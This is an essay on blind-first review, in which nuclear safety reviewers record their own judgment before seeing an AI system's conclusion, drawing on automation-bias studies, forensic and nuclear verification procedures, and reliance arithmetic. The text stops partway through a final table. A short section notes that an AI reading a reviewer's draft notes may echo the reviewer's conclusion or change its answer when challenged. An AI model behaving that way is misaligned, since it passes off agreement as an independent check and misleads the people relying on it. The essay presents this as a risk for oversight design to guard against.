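# Blind-first review: judging a safety-critical case before seeing the automated output

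## What blind-first review is and which errors it is meant to prevent

Blind-first review is a way of checking the conclusions of an automated system. A qualified person examines a case and records an initial assessment, with reasons and a level of confidence, before seeing what the system concluded. The reviewer then sees the system's output and may keep or change the assessment. This order is meant to keep the reviewer from being swayed by the system's answer when it is wrong.

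Suppose a reviewer at a nuclear regulator is checking an applicant's safety analysis of an emergency cooling system. The analysis is several hundred pages long and has to show that the fuel stays below a temperature limit after a pipe breaks. The file opens with an AI system's conclusion that the analysis meets the requirement, along with citations to the supporting pages. Those pages do show a temperature below the limit, but the calculation assumes that both pumps start, even though the requirement is to assume that one fails. A reviewer who starts with the AI's conclusion will probably read the cited pages, find them in order and sign. Starting with the requirement would give the reviewer a reason to ask about the pumps.

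Stein (2026) recommends blind-first review for safety-significant findings, meaning conclusions in which an undetected error could change a safety decision. The recommendation appears in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank in Washington. Stein bases the argument mainly on aviation, medicine and missile defence, because regulators have so far made little use of AI in nuclear review.

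### Omission, commission and anchoring

Automation bias means relying on an automated output instead of searching for evidence oneself. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error.

An omission error is a problem missed because the system did not flag it. For example, software compares a submission with two hundred requirements and flags four. The reviewer studies those four and closes the file, missing a fifth problem in a scanned appendix that the software could not read. The error came from the lack of a flag rather than from bad advice, so "automated output" has to include the absence of a flag as well as scores, summaries and warnings.

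A reviewer makes a commission error by following an automated output that is wrong. For example, the system reports that a valve's test record satisfies the standard, but the record belongs to an earlier model of the valve. The reviewer has the record open and accepts the finding anyway.

Anchoring occurs when a value or conclusion that someone sees early pulls their later judgment towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, when they showed that even an irrelevant number shifts people's later estimates towards it. For example, an AI summary might put the failure rate of a backup generator at one in a thousand starts. A reviewer who has seen the summary then works through the maintenance log and settles on one in seven hundred, but would have settled on one in three hundred from the log alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring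 as a facet of automation bias, and the two often occur together. It is still useful to distinguish them, because the anchored reviewer in this example read the whole log, so an instruction to check the evidence would not have helped.

### What the cockpit studies found

The best-known early demonstration of both error types used a simple flight simulator. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew with and without a computerised monitor, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures. Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map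 never were.

At six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. At six other events the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong directives. Over all 100 events the students with the aid still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, but the aid introduced errors that they would rarely have made alone.

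Being sceptical of the aid did little to protect the students. They estimated its reliability at about 82% on average, when it was 94%, but they still followed it.

Professional pilots behaved in a similar way. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that nearly all the pilots in a simulated flight shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who explained their decisions afterwards tended to remember confirming cues that had never appeared. This is a problem for a regulator that relies on written justifications, because a justification written after seeing the automated output may describe a check that did not happen.

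Skitka's group also tested remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either type of error, and neither did firmly instructing students to verify every directive or showing the word "Verify" on the display. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change omission errors.

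The bias did disappear when Skitka used written scenarios that put the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings side by side, each with a stated reliability. In one scenario, 61 students played a shift supervisor at a nuclear plant and decided whether to shut down the reactor. They showed no overall preference for the computer over the gauges. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had cut their search short, rather than looking at the gauges and dismissing them. If that is right, it is a good argument for blind-first review, because reviewers must search the evidence and commit to an assessment before they have any automated output to rely on.

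The students' task was very different from reviewing a nuclear file. They had gauges that they could read at a glance and knew to be infallible, which a safety reviewer does not have. Their task also kept their hands and eyes busy, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link poor monitoring of automation to conditions in which manual tasks compete for attention. A reviewer with months to read is under less of that pressure. Stein expects other problems in slow work, chiefly that reviewers who have found the output right for a year or two will stop sampling the underlying evidence, which an experiment lasting a few hours cannot test. The bias also persists with newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction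 took extra effort.

### Three ways to order the judgments

An organisation that wants both a human and a machine to judge a case can arrange the two judgments in several ways. In AI-first review, the reviewer can see the output before or while examining the case. This is the default when software prints its result at the top of the page.

In blind-first review with later revision, the reviewer records an initial assessment, sees the output and then makes the final decision. Psychologists have long used the same sequence under the name "judge-advisor system". *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a version in which participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated their confidence again.

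The remaining arrangement keeps the judgments fully independent. The reviewer never sees the output, and an adjudicator decides cases where the two conclusions differ. Researchers often work this way among themselves. For example, two people independently applied the selection criteria for Romeo and Conti's (2025) review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, and then met to resolve their disagreements. When one of the two parties is a machine, independence protects the reviewer's judgment completely, but the reviewer also loses the chance to learn from a good flag. The adjudicator does see the output, so the anchoring problem may shift from the reviewer to the adjudicator.

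These choices already arise in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources.

### How to measure reliance

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. The negative consultation rate is the share of all cases in which the reviewer changes a correct initial answer to a wrong final one after seeing the output. A made-up set of 100 yes-or-no cases shows how the three rates differ.

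| Automated output | Initial assessment | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 78 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

The system was wrong ten times and the reviewer ended up agreeing with it in six of those cases, so the over-reliance rate is 60%. The under-reliance rate is 3 out of 90, or about 3%. The negative consultation rate is only 4%, but the reviewer began with a correct answer and then saw wrong advice in just eight cases, and switched to the wrong answer in four of them. A low negative consultation rate can therefore mean either that reviewers resist bad advice or merely that the system seldom gives any.

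In the two cases in the last row of the table, the reviewer was wrong from the start and the output agreed. These cases are a problem for researchers because a simple count of accepted wrong outputs includes them, even though the output may not have changed the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases on the grounds that reliance can't be inferred when the initial decision matches the advice.

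For numerical judgments the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a serious flaw in an analysis at 40%. The system's figure is 80%, and after seeing it, the reviewer revises the estimate to 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25, so the reviewer moved a quarter of the way toward the system's figure. A weight of zero means the reviewer didn't move, one means the reviewer fully adopted the system's figure, and a negative value means the reviewer moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the initial estimate equals the system's figure, because the formula then divides by zero.

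Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 in general research on advice, and about 0.54 in a study of family doctors who estimated cancer risk with AI help. A higher weight is not necessarily worse. They note that a weight of around one half would generally be the rational choice when advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. The measure shows only how far the reviewer moved toward the output, so judging whether that shift was justified requires a separate assessment of the output.

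All of this depends on recording the initial assessment. If the reviewer in the example had seen the 80% first and then written down 50%, nobody could tell whether the output had raised the figure from 40% or had no effect. Researchers can estimate the average influence of AI-first review by comparing groups of people with and without the output, but they can't determine the influence in any single case. Blind-first review makes this possible because the file contains the reviewer's assessments from before and after seeing the output.

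Experimenters often use a form of blind-first review, mostly because they need a record of people's first decisions to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which asked participants to decide before they saw the advice. When everyone decides first, a study can show how far people then change their answers, but not what they would have done if they had seen the output from the start. Testing blind-first review requires comparing the two procedures. Twenty of the 22 studies also used lay participants, so their results are a weak guide to how specialists judge safety-critical cases.

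### How large the problem is

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) systematically reviewed 74 studies, selected from 13,821 papers, with a focus on healthcare. Most of the studies found that decision support improved performance overall. Goddard's thesis, which gives the full review, pooled four experiments in which the computer's advice was wrong. Clinicians who saw the advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases, compared with 172 of 407 for clinicians who did not see it. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

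Clinicians without any advice were wrong 42% of the time, so attributing the advised group's entire 54% error rate to the computer would blame it for many ordinary mistakes. The pool is also small, with only four experiments, and somewhat mixed. Three were about reading electrocardiograms, while the fourth compared computer-generated medication orders with handwritten ones, and computer-generated orders are hardly advice in the same sense.

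Goddard regarded negative consultations as the clearest measure of automation bias, because they count only answers that were right beforehand. In four studies they made up between 6% and 11% of cases. One of the four, on two diagnostic programs, found that doctors gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and dropped one in 6%. None of these figures comes with a control group, and people sometimes abandon a right answer on a second look even without a computer. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images alone and then again with AI at least two weeks later. Some of those reversals may also reflect ordinary variation between readings. The figures show that trained people do give up correct judgments when automated output contradicts them, but they can't be used to predict how often a nuclear safety reviewer would.

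Evidence for blind-first review has to show both that it makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong output and that it improves their final decisions. It can do the first without the second, because a reviewer who has committed to an answer may also resist output that is right. In the table of 100 cases, the reviewer began with 86 correct assessments and finished with 91. Suppose a new procedure made that reviewer more stubborn, saving three of the four correct answers lost to bad advice but also blocking six of the nine good corrections. Negative consultations would fall from four to one, but correct final decisions would also fall, from 91 to 88. Whether a regulator should accept that trade depends on which three errors the procedure prevents and which six it leaves uncorrected, since a missed flaw in a cooling system and a needless query to the applicant each count as one wrong answer.

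## How a blind-first review is run: what written procedures require

Stein's recommendation for blind-first review is only a few sentences long and does not specify who withholds the automated output, when the reviewer may change the initial assessment, or who settles a disagreement. Forensic scientists and nuclear authorities have written more detailed procedures for similar problems, and a regulator could adapt most of their rules.

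### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

In 2015, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking for forensic examiners who compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a handwritten note, with reference material from a suspect. An examiner who studies the suspect's handwriting first may then find its features in the note because the examiner is looking for them. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror calls this circular reasoning and notes that the FBI's laboratory moved to a more linear approach partly because such reasoning had contributed to a mistaken fingerprint identification.

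Under the procedure, the examiner studies the trace and writes down its distinctive features before seeing the reference material. The examiner may revise the analysis afterwards but must document any change. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* quotes a further rule from the original proposal, "a balanced restriction on the changes that are permitted post exposure".

Dror and Jeff Kukucka later expanded the method to cover decisions that don't involve comparing two samples. The expert still starts with the actual evidence, and any other information they need is then ordered by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a forensic pathologist, who should examine the body before learning anything else about the case. Dror would also have a detective watch camera recordings before reading eyewitness testimony.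 CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from a US research centre on forensic statistics, describes a worksheet that helps laboratories apply the method to casework.

These criteria can conflict. An AI system's conclusion about a safety analysis is highly relevant, which is a reason to show it early, but it is also highly biasing and is an interpretation rather than evidence. The rule is to start with the actual evidence, so the automated output comes last.

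In nuclear review, unlike handwriting comparison, the reviewer's main evidence already contains a conclusion, because the applicant wrote the safety analysis to show that the design is acceptable. Withholding the AI's conclusion still leaves the reviewer exposed to the applicant's. A reviewer following the forensic model closely would read the requirement first, then the design data, then the applicant's argument, and finally the automated output. That order may be hard to keep in a long file whose chapters refer to one another. Forensic scientists have a similar difficulty, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* concludes that it remains unclear how investigators could apply the expanded method at a real scene.

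### Independent and concurrent verification

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) covers people who operate nuclear facilities, for example by opening valves and setting switches. The department has since archived the guide, but it explains unusually clearly why the person who checks the work should stay away from the person who did it.

Suppose a verifier watches an operator read a procedure, check a label, turn a valve and tick off the step. The verifier will naturally assume the operator did it correctly, even if the operator misread the label. The guide therefore separates the two "by time and distance". The verifier comes later, works through the same procedure and checks the label and valve personally.

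Sometimes a later check would be useless or too late. For example, operators often set a partly open valve by closing it and counting the turns as they reopen it, so a verifier who repeated the count would undo the original setting. For such tasks the guide allows concurrent dual verification, in which the verifier watches the work. Even then, the operator and the verifier each identify the component independently and agree on the action before the operator acts.

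In AI-first review, the reviewer is like a verifier who watches the work being done. AI-first review seldom has a comparable justification, because reading a safety analysis does not change the plant and the reviewer can finish before seeing the automated output.

The guide's closest parallel to document review is a calculation that staff make before starting a reactor. They estimate the control rod position at which the reactor will become critical, meaning that the chain reaction sustains itself. In at least two incidents, nobody noticed an error in this estimate until the startup was under way. The department responded by requiring two independent calculations, and a manager must reconcile any difference between them before startup. If a computer code does the calculation, staff must determine the inputs twice, independently. The same precaution matters with AI, because a reviewer who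 recalculates a safety margin from figures the AI extracted will repeat any mistake in the extraction.

Verifiers who find a valve in the wrong position must not correct it. They stop and notify a supervisor, because the mismatch could be the verifier's own mistake. The rule is also useful in blind-first review, since a disagreement between the reviewer and the automated output shows that one of them is wrong but not which one.

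### Peer review of safety cases in the UK

In the UK, the operator of a nuclear site must arrange for its safety cases, the documents that justify an installation's safety, to be assessed. *LC 14* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, describes two kinds of check. Peer reviewers ask whether the authors identified the hazards properly, made acceptable assumptions and used recognised methods. For the more safety-significant cases, the operator may also need an independent nuclear safety assessment by people outside both operations and the group that produced the case. A nuclear safety committee then considers the case.

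How much checking a document gets depends on the potential hazard, including the hazard if its authors did their work badly, rather than on the estimated risk. This makes sense because the risk estimate may come from the analysis being checked.

The UK rules require the assessor to be independent of the people who wrote the case, but they don't set the order in which the assessor reads the material. An assessor from a separate department could read an AI-written summary first and still comply. Blind-first review therefore also needs a rule about what the assessor may see before judging the case.

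| Procedure | Separation | Documentation | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sequential unmasking | Examiner studies the trace before the reference material | Features of the trace, and any changes | Allowed within limits |
| Independent verification (US) | Verifier checks at a later time, away from the operator | Check against a written procedure or checklist | Verifier reports a mismatch and a supervisor resolves it |
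| Concurrent dual verification (US) | Both people identify the component separately, then the verifier watches | Check against a written procedure or checklist | Both agree before the operator acts |
| Independent nuclear safety assessment (UK) | Assessor is outside the authoring group and operations | Findings, and how the operator dealt with them | Operator responds and a committee considers the case |
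| Stein's recommendation | Reviewer forms an initial assessment before seeing the automated output | Doubts, alternative interpretations and disagreements with the output | No rule |

### The procedure step by step

Combining these rules gives a nine-step procedure, illustrated here with an invented check of a plant's backup batteries, using simplified figures. The batteries must be able to run the safety equipment for four hours after the plant loses all other power, with the batteries near the end of their life and the room at 10°C. The applicant has concluded from its analysis that they can, and an AI system has already compared the analysis with the requirement.

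1. Assemble the evidence without the automated output. A coordinator who takes no part in the assessment gives the reviewer the requirement, the full submission and the supporting documents. Holding back the output prevents anchoring, and providing the full submission keeps the AI from steering the reviewer's search. The battery reviewer receives the applicant's calculation, the manufacturer's data and the electrical drawings.

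2. Assess the case, starting from the requirement. This guards against omission errors, because the reviewer looks for everything the requirement demands and not just for what the system flagged. The safety equipment draws 350 amps, so four hours takes 1,400 amp-hours. New batteries hold 2,000 amp-hours, and the applicant allows for ageing by counting only 80% of that, or 1,600. But the requirement also mentions a cold room. The manufacturer's data show that the batteries deliver only 84% of their capacity at 10°C, which leaves 1,344 amp-hours. They fall short by 56.

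3. Record the conclusion, the reasons and the level of confidence. The reasons should include page references and anything the reviewer did not check. Writing them down now prevents the reviewer from constructing a justification later to fit the output, and the confidence level helps an adjudicator distinguish a firm finding from a guess. The battery reviewer records "does not conform" with 85% confidence, because the temperature data are for a slightly older battery model.

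4. Lock the record. The software saves a dated copy that nobody can edit. Otherwise the reviewer could tidy up the initial assessment after the reveal, perhaps in good faith, and erase the evidence of having changed position.

5. Reveal the automated output. The coordinator releases it only once the record is locked. Stein wants such outputs to show their assumptions and known limits prominently and to link each finding to its source. The output should also distinguish parts of the file that the system checked without finding a problem from parts it could not read, so that the reviewer does not take its silence as reassurance. In the example, the output is "conforms", on the grounds that 1,600 amp-hours exceeds 1,400. It also notes that the drawings show a 20-amp emergency lighting panel missing from the applicant's list of equipment. The panel raises the need to 1,480 amp-hours, which is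 still below 1,600.

6. Compare the reasons as well as the conclusions. Two assessments can agree on "conforms" while relying on incompatible assumptions, and a comparison of the verdicts alone would miss that. Here the conclusions differ, and the output contains a fact that the reviewer had missed.

7. Revise only with a stated reason. To guard against commission errors, the reason should point to evidence in the file and not to the output itself. "The system found that it conforms" would not be enough. The reviewer finds the lighting panel on the drawing and raises the shortfall from 56 to 136 amp-hours. The conclusion stays the same, because the output ignored the effect of the cold.

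8. Adjudicate any remaining disagreement. This step guards against a reviewer who gives in to the system and against one who stubbornly refuses to. A second reviewer, who has seen neither conclusion, works from the same documents and also finds that the batteries are too small in a cold room. The regulator asks the applicant to correct the design or the calculation.

9. Log the whole sequence, including who saw what and when. Without a log, the regulator can't learn from its disagreements. The battery case reveals that the system overlooked a temperature condition, so staff can look for the same error in its other findings. Stein also recommends tracking how often reviewers accept the output and how often they catch seeded errors. The coordinator needs a list of the seeded errors in order to remove them before anyone makes a final decision.

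The revision step is probably the weakest part of the procedure. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* examined how people classify deaths from a single gunshot wound, such as suicide or homicide. Participants who saw the autopsy first changed their initial conclusions to fit the background information they received later. Whichever came first, participants relied more on the background than on the autopsy. This may have been reasonable, since an autopsy often can't establish who fired a gun and the circumstances can help. Still, the result suggests that recording an initial assessment does little to protect it from later information when the evidence behind it is inconclusive. In a nuclear review, a reviewer could defend the battery calculation against a contrary output fairly easily, but would find it much harder to defend a judgment about whether a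 new material will age acceptably.

A regulator could use the recorded confidence to set a "balanced restriction" on changes to the assessment. For example, a reviewer who was 60% confident could revise the assessment after citing a page in the file, while one who was 95% confident would also need a colleague's agreement. This would make it harder for reviewers to abandon findings they were confident in, but it would also slow correction when those findings were wrong.

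### How the output leaks

A blind-first review fails if the reviewer learns the automated output before judging the case. The most obvious way this can happen is through the worklist, where review software may mark some files with a coloured flag or sort them by risk. Hiding the flags on the first few files would not help if the reviewer can see that other files have none. The software has to remove all flags, scores and risk-based ordering from the reviewer's list.

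Even a number alone can influence a reviewer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* found that people judged faces to be more alike when software had supposedly given them a high similarity score, although the scores were random. A label can have a similar effect. In *Decision-making at the crime scene*, Dutch forensic team leaders acknowledged that it is hard to keep an open mind once someone has labelled an incident a particular type of crime. A file named "battery capacity discrepancy" would create the same problem for a nuclear reviewer.

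AI-written summaries are harder to handle because they may look like background material. A summary of the battery analysis could omit the system's verdict but describe the ageing allowance in detail and never mention temperature. The reviewer would then start from the system's selection of issues. It is safer to withhold the summary and any tables of AI-extracted figures until the reveal.

The same problem arises when the AI chooses the documents. If the system selects six documents out of sixty as relevant to battery capacity, and the manufacturer's temperature data are not among them, the reviewer can read all six independently and still miss the flaw. Reviewers need the complete index and a way to search it that does not rank results by what the system used. This takes longer, and some reviewers will need help finding things in a very large file. A librarian or a separate search tool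 could help, although the tool might fail to read the same scanned pages that the AI failed to read.

Colleagues can leak the output too. A project manager who has seen it may mention that "the battery section looks fine" or ask why the review is taking so long. An applicant may have run its own AI check and described the result in a cover letter. A reviewer who remembers the output from an earlier version of the same submission is also no longer blind to it.

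Finally, the assignment of a case can reveal what the system concluded. Suppose the system flags 50 of 1,000 findings, and the regulator sends only those 50 for blind-first review. Every reviewer who receives one can work out that the system flagged it. If the regulator mixes in 50 unflagged findings, the chance that an assigned finding was flagged falls to one in two, still ten times the overall rate of one in twenty. A better solution is to choose cases by the importance of the requirement, before anyone looks at the output. Reviewers can then tell from the assignment that the subject matters for safety, but not what the system concluded.

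A coordinator cannot prevent every leak. *Decision-making at the crime scene* recommends that investigators keep systematic records of the information they receive before and during an examination, and reviewers could do the same. A reviewer who overhears the output should be able to report this without being blamed. The coordinator can then pass the case to another reviewer or, if nobody else is qualified, record it as an AI-first review.

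### Why the AI must not see the reviewer's notes

The reviewer can also influence the AI system. If the system can read the reviewer's draft, its output may repeat the reviewer's conclusion, as sometimes happened in the trial by Everett and colleagues when doctors gave their diagnoses first. The reviewer would then mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

This could easily happen by accident, because many automated office assistants search every document in a shared folder, and a reviewer's unfinished notes might be in the same folder as the submission. Suppose the battery reviewer had overlooked the temperature condition and written "capacity looks adequate, 1,600 against 1,400". A system that read the note might repeat the comparison in more polished language, and the file would appear to contain two assessments when it contained only one.

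The simplest protection is to generate the automated output before the reviewer begins and store a dated copy where the reviewer can't open it. If the system must run again because the applicant sends a new document, it should run without access to the reviewer's notes. Once the reviewer has seen the output, questioning the AI about a disagreement can be useful, but if the AI changes its answer when challenged, the new answer is not an independent opinion. The log should keep the original output separate from any later conversation.

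### Who settles a disagreement

The simplest rule is that the reviewer decides when the reviewer and the software disagree. US labelling of mammography software as a "second reader" follows this rule. The radiologist reads the images first, then consults the software's marks and makes the final decision. This rule takes little extra work and leaves one named person responsible, as Stein recommends, but it makes reviewers judge disputes in which they are a party. If managers dislike delays, a reviewer may find it easier to accept "conforms" than to defend an objection.

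The regulator could instead send disputed cases to a second blind reviewer. In the made-up table of 100 cases, the initial assessment and the automated output differed in 20. The reviewer settled 13 of these correctly after the reveal, which brought the total of correct final decisions to 91. A second reviewer who was right in 16 of the 20 would raise the total to 94, but one who was right in only 12 would lower it to 90. So the second reviewer has to be right in more than 65% of the disputed cases to improve on the first. This is harder than it may seem, because disputed cases are probably more difficult than average. Some nuclear topics may not have a second qualified reviewer.

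A panel can hear the reasons on both sides and is better suited to questions of engineering judgment, where a third verdict of "conforms" or "does not conform" would not resolve much. To keep the panel from anchoring on the automated output, a coordinator could present both assessments in the same format without saying which came from the AI, although the writing style might reveal it. Panels also spread responsibility, so one member should sign the decision and explain it.

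A regulator could combine these rules by treating added and dropped concerns differently. After seeing the automated output, a reviewer could add a concern, such as the missing lighting panel, without anyone else's agreement. Dropping a concern because the output was "conforms" would need a second person's agreement, since a wrong output could do the most harm here. The drawback is that more unfounded concerns would reach the applicant as questions.

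None of these rules applies when the reviewer and the system make the same mistake. This happens in two of the 100 cases, so even with a perfect adjudicator only 98 decisions would be correct. To find such errors, the regulator would also have to send a random sample of the agreed cases to a second blind reviewer.

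## Theory: what independence gains and what early commitment costs

A reviewer adds nothing to an automated check by missing the same flaws. Suppose a system and a reviewer each miss 30% of the flaws in a set of safety analyses. If their misses are unrelated, both of them miss only 30% of 30%, or 9%. If the reviewer misses exactly the flaws that the system missed, 30% still get through. The general formula is:

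share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m is the share that each check misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, which is zero when the misses are unrelated and one when they are identical. The m² term is the overlap expected by chance, and the remaining term, ρm(1 − m), is the extra overlap due to the correlation. With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the share that both checks miss is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, or 19.5%.

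Subtracting this from m gives the reviewer's contribution, (1 − ρ)m(1 − m). Of every 100 flaws, the reviewer catches 21 that the system missed when the correlation is zero, but only 10.5 when it is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 halves the reviewer's contribution whatever the miss rate.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which one decision-maker copies another in a certain share of cases and judges independently in the rest. When both are equally accurate, that share equals the correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore describe a reviewer who adopts the automated output unchecked in half of all cases and judges the other half independently. This reviewer still misses 30% of flaws overall, so a manager who tracked only the miss rate would notice nothing wrong.

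Independence can matter more than skill. If the system misses 30% of flaws and a reviewer misses 25%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, about 17% of flaws get past both. A weaker reviewer who misses 40%, but independently of the system, would reduce that to 12%.

Blind-first review stops the reviewer from copying the system, but their misses can be correlated for other reasons. Some flaws are harder to find than others. If the system and the reviewer each miss 10% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, 13% of all flaws get past both. That is a correlation of about 0.19, although neither has influenced the other. They may also lack the same information. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, notes that the bias from shared information does not shrink as more judges join. If an applicant leaves a failed test out of the submission, ten blind reviewers will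 all lack that result.

Berger and colleagues measured how far people and machines agreed beyond chance in six datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, rearrest and world events. In five of the six, people agreed more with each other than with the machine. This suggests that a system can be a more independent second check than a colleague, as long as neither has access to the other's answer. Most of the machines were small statistical models or image classifiers, but the one language model, which forecast world events, fitted the same pattern. But a language model trained on the same engineering handbooks as the reviewers might share more of their assumptions.

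### Why people give advice too little weight

Blind-first review may also make reviewers resist output that is right. The evidence comes from judge-advisor experiments, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) helped to establish in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. People who have formed their own view usually give advice less weight than it deserves, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They also found that advisers can lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. If a regulator tests its reviewers with seeded errors, the reviewers might therefore start to distrust output that is usually right.

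Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again with their own answer and another student's estimate, and could revise their answer. They earned a bonus for accurate final answers. On average, they gave the advice a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less weight than their own estimate.

The paper's sample question shows how this can make an answer less accurate. Someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so averaging the two dates would be almost exactly right. Moving only 27% of the way toward the adviser's date gives 1885, which is 16 years too late.

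Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. This would also explain why the more knowledgeable students discounted advice more, since they could recall more support for their own answers. If so, nuclear specialists may be especially hard to persuade. But the strength of discounting varies, and the family doctors mentioned earlier moved about halfway towards the AI's figures.

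Students also gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimates. A person who guesses that a town is 10 miles away may adjust the guess when an adviser says 15, but dismiss an adviser who says 80. In a safety review, a large gap between the reviewer's initial assessment and the automated output means at least one is badly wrong. A reviewer who discounts advice far from their own view would be least open to correction in those cases.

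It is less clear that recording an initial assessment causes the discounting. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had students estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. Some students knew the food and gave their own estimate first. Others saw only a letter instead of the food's name, so they had to rely entirely on the advice. The researchers called this second group "blindfolded", but these students saw the advice without knowing which food it was about. A blind-first reviewer knows the case and hasn't yet seen the advice.

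The blindfolded students had a lower average error than those who knew the food, 66 calories compared with 76. The students who knew the food had started with an average error of 91, and they kept their first estimate unchanged in 52.5% of cases. Averaging their first estimate with the five other estimates would have reduced their error to 55.

In a second experiment nobody gave an initial estimate, and the students who knew the food saw the advice immediately. Their average error was again 76. Apparently people form a view as soon as they understand the question and then favour advice that agrees with it, whether or not they have written anything down. A knowledgeable reviewer may therefore discount the output in AI-first review too, and blind-first review might add little to that discounting.

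The experiments may still understate how strongly commitment affects reviewers at a regulator. The students worked alone on neutral questions, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that the wish to stay consistent could be powerful when an opinion is public or changing it is embarrassing. A reviewer who has signed and locked an initial assessment that colleagues will read is much closer to that situation.

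Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel consider discounting advice justified when the decision-maker knows more than the advisers. But *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, argues that even equal weighting gives expert advisers too little influence. Another chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that being too trusting can have very bad consequences in ordinary life. A safety regulator has similar reasons for caution, though ignoring a correct warning can also be dangerous.

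### How the two effects trade off

Theory therefore predicts that blind-first review will reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula that shows how these changes affect accuracy. It assumes yes-or-no decisions and a person who never switches when the AI agrees:

accuracy with advice = p_H·p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − b) + (1 − p_H)·p_AI·g

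Here p_H and p_AI are the shares of cases that the person and the AI each get right alone. Good switches, g, are the share of cases in which the person is wrong at first and adopts the AI's right answer. Bad switches, b, are the share in which the person is right at first and adopts the AI's wrong answer.

Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time, a system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the system is right in 18% of cases, and only the reviewer is right in 8%. Let g be the share of the first group in which the reviewer adopts the system's correct answer, and b the share of the second in which the reviewer adopts its wrong answer. Lowering g by ten percentage points reduces accuracy by 1.8 points, while lowering b by ten points raises it by only 0.8 points. To break even, a new procedure has to cut b by 2.25 times as many points as it cuts g.

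That ratio is the system's odds of being right, 9 to 1, divided by the reviewer's, 4 to 1. It grows as the system improves, so a reviewer's stubbornness reduces overall accuracy more when the system is better.

### Using a second person to break ties

One way to avoid the problem is never to ask the reviewer to weigh the AI's output. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second blind reviewer makes the final decision. An earlier paper, *Confirmation trees*, proposed the method and tested it on the diagnosis of skin lesions.

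If all the judgments are independent and both people are equally accurate, the accuracy of the tree is:

p_H·p_AI + p_H²(1 − p_AI) + (1 − p_H)·p_AI·p_H

The terms cover the three ways to reach a right answer: the first person and the AI are both right, the AI is wrong but both people are right, or the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. With the same 80% and 90%, 1,000 findings would divide as follows.

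| First reviewer | Automated output | Second reviewer | Final decision | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | Right | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 144 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 36 |
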